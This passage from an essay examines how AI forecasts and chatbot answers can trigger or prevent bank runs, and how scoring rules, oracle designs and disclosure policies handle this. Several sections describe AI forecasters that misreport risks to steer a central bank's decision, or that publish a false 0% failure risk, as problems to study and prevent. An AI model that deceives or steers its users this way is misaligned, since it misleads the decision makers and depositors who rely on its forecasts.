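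It would also learn slowly. If 5 of 4,000 banks fail each year and the system hides 1% of its forecasts, it will learn from a failure about once every 20 years. A developer could train it on old bank failures instead, since no AI forecast influenced those. But a system trained only on the past might still start to steer outcomes once it detects that people read its answers. Rubi Hudson, an economist at the University of Toronto, raises this possibility in work discussed below. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that a forecaster that ignores its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely.

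Hiding an answer is especially hard for a chatbot, because a worried customer who got no reply would quickly ask another one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after a forecast is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this problem by hiding the answer only inside the system's own model of the world. Users still get answers, but the forecast is only as good as that model.

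### Forecasts for each possible decision

A central bank considering an emergency loan to a bank could ask for two forecasts, one of the chance that the bank fails with the loan and one of the chance that it fails without it. Each forecast takes the loan decision as given, so the forecaster cannot change the outcome of that decision, but it can still influence which decision the central bank makes.

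Suppose a bank's true chance of failing is 40% with a central bank loan and 90% without one. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the central bank lends, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.24, because the outcome is hard to predict. If it claims that the bank has a 95% chance of failing even with the loan, the central bank refuses to lend, and the forecaster's honest 90% forecast for that case has an expected squared error of only 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody sees what the loan would have done. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision maker relies on a single forecaster and always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest advice.

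Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves it by adding a second forecaster and scoring each on how much better it did than the other:

score of forecaster 1 = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen decision, q is the true distribution of outcomes after that decision, and s is a proper scoring rule. With more than two forecasters, the second term is the average score of the others.

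If both forecasters are honest, both score zero whatever the central bank decides. Steering it towards refusing the loan would cut both errors from 0.24 to 0.09, but the scores would stay at zero because they depend on the difference between the errors. If both claim that the risk with a loan is 95%, either can gain by switching to the true 40%. Hudson's decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so it would now lend, and the honest forecaster would win by 0.30. If a forecaster instead put the risk without a loan at 10%, the central bank would refuse the loan and that forecaster would lose to an honest rival by 0.64.

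Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option it would choose if it knew the truth, and gets a true forecast for that option. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind works, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce honest advice by chance. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained without competition learned to steer the decision maker's choice. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Forecasters trained with competition became more accurate on both measures, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

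The proofs assume the forecasters have the same information. Competition still worked in a simulation where forecasters disagreed, but that was a toy environment. The options also have to be specific, because "lend" leaves the amount and terms open, and a forecaster could influence those.

For bank runs, the more serious limit is that publishing a forecast can itself cause a run. Depositors who read "90% without a loan" may withdraw their money before the central bank has decided whether to lend. Zero-sum scoring can also reward forecasters for causing a run if they compete over a simple public forecast. Suppose two forecasters publish a 2% chance of failure for a bank on the S-shaped curve, and depositors follow whichever forecast is more alarming. If one switches to 98%, it makes the bank fail and beats its rival by about 0.92. Hudson's method is therefore better suited to confidential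 advice for a single decision maker than to public forecasts.

Another way to weaken the motive to steer is to use a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the price ends up close to a fixed point, but their result does not determine which one. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a price jump from 19% to 50% within about a day publicly reclassifies an event from unlikely to plausible. On the S-shaped curve, that jump would raise a bank's chance of failing from 8% to 50%.

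### Choosing among correct forecasts

When forecasts of 2% and 98% would each be correct if published, a developer could instruct the system to publish the one that leads to fewer failures. Leaving the choice to training does not make it neutral. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the danger that deploying an AI system moves people to a worse equilibrium, and notes that the timing, scale and interface of the launch may determine which equilibrium they reach.

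Whether an outcome is "worse" depends on how welfare is measured. The paper gives two example measures, the total for everyone and the result for whoever does worst, which can rank a bank's outcomes differently. When everyone runs on the small bank with 100 depositors, 70 people get £1 and 30 get nothing. Closing the bank and paying everyone 70p gives the same total, but the worst-off depositors get 70p instead of nothing.

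A welfare goal also needs an honesty requirement. Perdomo mentions that a developer can choose a loss function that pushes events towards a particular outcome. A system rewarded only for banks' survival would publish a 0% risk of failure for every bank, because that keeps depositors calmest. Compared with the correct forecast, this would barely reduce the risk at a strong bank, but it would cut the risk at the weaker bank discussed earlier from 99.6% to 8%. An honest forecast may therefore cause a weak bank to fail, and whoever runs the system will be most tempted to drop the honesty requirement in a crisis.

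One test for manipulation is whether a forecast still works after its publisher explains how it was chosen. If depositors know that a forecaster publishes the calmest correct forecast, it remains correct and they still have good reason to stay. By this standard, choosing among correct forecasts under a published rule is not manipulation. A forecast of 0% for the weaker bank fails the test, because depositors who knew the rule would ignore it. A publisher who owned shares in the bank would have to disclose that too, since depositors might otherwise trust a rule that serves someone else's interests.

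It is harder to say who should set the goal. An AI company has no mandate to decide which banks deserve a calm forecast. A bank supervisor does, but the European stress tests of 2010 and 2011 give reason to doubt that supervisors will be strict in a crisis. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, argues that governance should take precedence over automation wherever errors are very harmful, and advises against automatic retraining in those cases. A legislature could reasonably set the goal in public, while a body independent of the supervisor checks the forecasts.

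Oesterheld and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by using such a forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. Deposit insurance can create that situation. If insured depositors were so calm that even a forecast of a 90% chance of failure left the bank with only a 50% chance of failing, the S-shaped curve would have one correct forecast, below 0.1%.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

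If a forecast is dangerous because everybody reads it, its owner could sell it to a few clients or hold it back for a while. Either choice hurts the people who are not told. Suppose an insolvent bank owes 100 uninsured depositors £1 each and has assets worth £70, whether it sells them now or later. If some depositors withdraw their full £1 first, the rest get less than the 70p each they would have received in an equal split.

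| Who learns the truth | Those who leave first get | The rest get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at once, and the bank closes | – | 70p each |
| 30 clients of a forecasting service | £1 each | 57p each |
| Nobody for a week, in which 10 people happen to withdraw | £1 each | 67p each |

The 30 clients gain £9 between them, and the other 70 depositors lose the same amount. Secrecy for a week costs existing depositors less, but someone who pays in £1 during that week loses 33p of it, so a person depositing the proceeds of a house sale could lose a great deal.

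Limiting a forecast to a few clients may not limit its effects. Correia and colleagues describe a theory in which people abandon a bank's debt because they fear that others have private information about it. Once depositors hear that a forecasting service's clients are withdrawing their money from a bank, they can infer the warning without reading it.

Delaying publication of a forecast is easier to defend if someone uses the time to address the bank's problems. Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the manufacturer first and publish later. A forecaster could likewise warn the bank's supervisor, who might arrange a loan, a sale or an orderly closure. Setting a publication date in advance would limit the harm to new depositors and prevent the delay from becoming permanent.

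A developer can also limit what the system may say. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of approved answers. They intended it to stop a very capable system from manipulating its users, but their advice on what to ask it also applies to banks. A good question has an answer that doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it, and the worst questions are those where naming a possibility can make it likely. By this standard, "How much of my money is insured?" is a good question for a chatbot, while "Will my bank fail this week?", which customers are more likely to ask, is a bad one.

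### What a chatbot could answer during a rumour

Suppose a British saver with £40,000 in a bank sees posts claiming the bank is about to close, and asks a chatbot whether her money is safe. The chatbot could reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | Is it true? | Does it help her? | If millions receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There is a 4% chance that your bank will fail this month" | Hard to check, and the reply may change the risk | Barely, since her money is insured | It works as a public forecast, and an alarming one |
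| "Your bank is safe" | Usually, but the chatbot doesn't know | It calms her, perhaps wrongly | People stay calm until one such bank fails, then doubt every reply |
| "I can't comment on individual banks" | Yes | No, she goes back to the posts | Little effect if it covers every bank, but alarming if it covers one |
| Her insurance, dated facts and what is unknown | Yes, if the facts are right | Yes | Insured customers lose their reason to leave, but uninsured ones may go |

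The last reply could read as follows, with invented details about the bank:

"Deposit insurance covers up to £120,000 per person at each authorised bank. Your £40,000 is covered in full unless you have more than £80,000 with other brands that share this bank's licence. The bank's latest accounts, published on 30 July, show a profit and more capital than the rules require. As of 2 p.m. today, I have found posts saying the bank will close, but no evidence that it will and no statement from the regulator. I don't know how many customers are withdrawing money. My advice would be different if you had more than £120,000 there or needed the money within the next few days."

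This reply is longer than the others, and the chatbot may first have to ask her how much she has and in which country. But it addresses her main concern, which is whether she could lose money. It also leaves out any guess about other customers, which the chatbot could not check and which would be the most likely part to start a run. A real reply should link to the accounts and the insurance scheme so she does not have to trust the chatbot.

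*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a global prediction platform, recommends limiting self-fulfilment by phrasing forecasts conditionally and showing several scenarios side by side. A forecast for the small bank might then be "If most customers stay, everyone will be paid, but if a third leave this week, the rest will lose money." This is true whatever customers do, but it also gives each of them a reason to watch the others, so an insured saver is better off not seeing it.

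Varying the replies so that customers do not all receive the same signal would mean giving some of them worse information on purpose, and it might not help. In a two-depositor example, *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) finds that making the depositors' information more alike can reduce the largest possible run. A depositor with good news has less reason to withdraw if she can assume that the other depositor has good news too.

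The factual reply could help most where many customers are insured but don't know it, as seems to have been the case in Toyokawa. At SVB, where almost all deposits were uninsured, the same reply would have given most customers a reason to leave.

### When the model does not know

The factual reply works only if it is accurate and discloses the limits of the model's information. A model relying on training data from before December 2025 might still give the old British deposit insurance limit of £85,000. That answer could give a saver with £100,000 a false reason to withdraw, because £15,000 of her money would appear to be at risk.

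Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis tests them on factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. The GPT-6 Astra figure predates the current version of the test, so it is only roughly comparable with Google's. A model that knows more is also not necessarily more careful. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers on the current test, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, which penalises wrong answers.

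The test measures recall, and a chatbot that searches the web can look up a bank's accounts or the insurance limit. But it can never find out whether the bank will survive the week, because no web page has that answer. The rate is also an average over questions, not users, so a low rate does not rule out a model that gives much the same guess about a particular bank to everyone who asks.

No leading AI developer seems to have published a policy on what its chatbot should say during a financial panic. A short policy would cover most cases if it required the chatbot to explain deposit insurance coverage first, cite dated sources, treat every bank alike, and never invent a probability or a reassurance. Supervisors and deposit insurers could test chatbots against these rules before a rumour starts.

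### A customer with uninsured money in a failing bank

A chatbot's warning would help a customer with uninsured money in a failing bank but harm the other depositors, and the factual reply does not resolve this conflict.

At the insolvent bank with £70 for 100 depositors, warning one person in time gets her £1 instead of 70p and costs each of the others 0.3p. If the chatbot warns everyone and the bank has to sell its assets in a rush for £50, half of the depositors get £1 and the rest get nothing. The warning has destroyed £20, as well as moving money from slow customers to fast ones. If the bank was solvent, the loss is larger: a full run on the original small bank destroys £50.

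The case for candour is still strong. The customer asked a direct question and will rely on the answer, as she would rely on a lawyer's or an accountant's. If the chatbot keeps quiet, she bears a loss for the benefit of strangers without having agreed to it. Large depositors often hear bad news anyway, as SVB's customers did from their investors, so silence mainly disadvantages people without such contacts. An insolvent bank that stays open can also take in new deposits and lose more money. And if customers learn that a chatbot withholds bad news, they will stop believing its reassurances about sound banks.

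The main reasons for a chatbot to be restrained about warning customers are how many people it reaches and how often it would be wrong. A friend's warning affects one household, while a chatbot's developer is in effect choosing a reply for every customer who asks. Most of the chatbot's warnings would probably be wrong, because few banks fail. Suppose 20 of 10,000 banks will fail within a month, and a system recognises 90% of them but also flags 2% of the sound ones. It would flag 18 failing banks and about 200 sound ones, so 92% of its warnings would be false. Each false warning could start a run that harms customers who never asked the chatbot anything.

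These arguments are mostly about different statements, so they conflict less than they seem to. The error rate is a reason not to announce that a bank will fail, but it doesn't justify hiding a published loss or the amount a customer has at risk. If an SVB customer had asked, a chatbot should have told them about the bond losses in the bank's annual report. I think chatbots should disclose facts like these but avoid predicting what other depositors will do unless they can show evidence for the prediction.

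A customer with uninsured deposits may not need a prediction to decide whether to move her money. Suppose she has £200,000 in one British bank, of which £80,000 is uninsured, and expects to lose a tenth of the uninsured part if the bank fails. Her expected loss is £320 if the chance of failure is 4%, and £40 even if it is 0.5%. Moving the money takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even if the bank is almost certainly sound. A chatbot could explain this whenever a user mentions a large balance, months before any rumour starts. People would then move their money at different times, and fewer would have a reason to run later.

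Careful wording doesn't help once a run has begun. At SVB on 9 March 2023, no honest wording could have persuaded uninsured customers to leave their money in the bank. Only a change in what they stood to lose could have made that sensible.

Deposit insurance and central bank lending can help prevent runs, and depositors may be able to do some of this themselves. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, placed 15 AI depositors at a simulated bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. When the depositors could not communicate, the bank failed in 77% of trials, and with four of the seven language models tested, it failed every time. The researchers then let depositors form a coalition whose members promised to leave their money in, could see how much the others had committed, and had to give notice before leaving. The failure rate fell to 26%. Across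 this and two similar financial games, promises worked best when many participants made them early, before defensive behaviour had spread.

The 77% is not an estimate for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could survive or fail, and every depositor in a trial used the same model. The simulation also enforced the promises automatically, whereas real depositors would need a contract and enough time to sign it. But if the bank is solvent, a coalition gives a customer who can see that enough others are committed a selfish reason to stay. At an insolvent bank, the promise would lock in her loss, so her chatbot should show her the bank's accounts before she signs.
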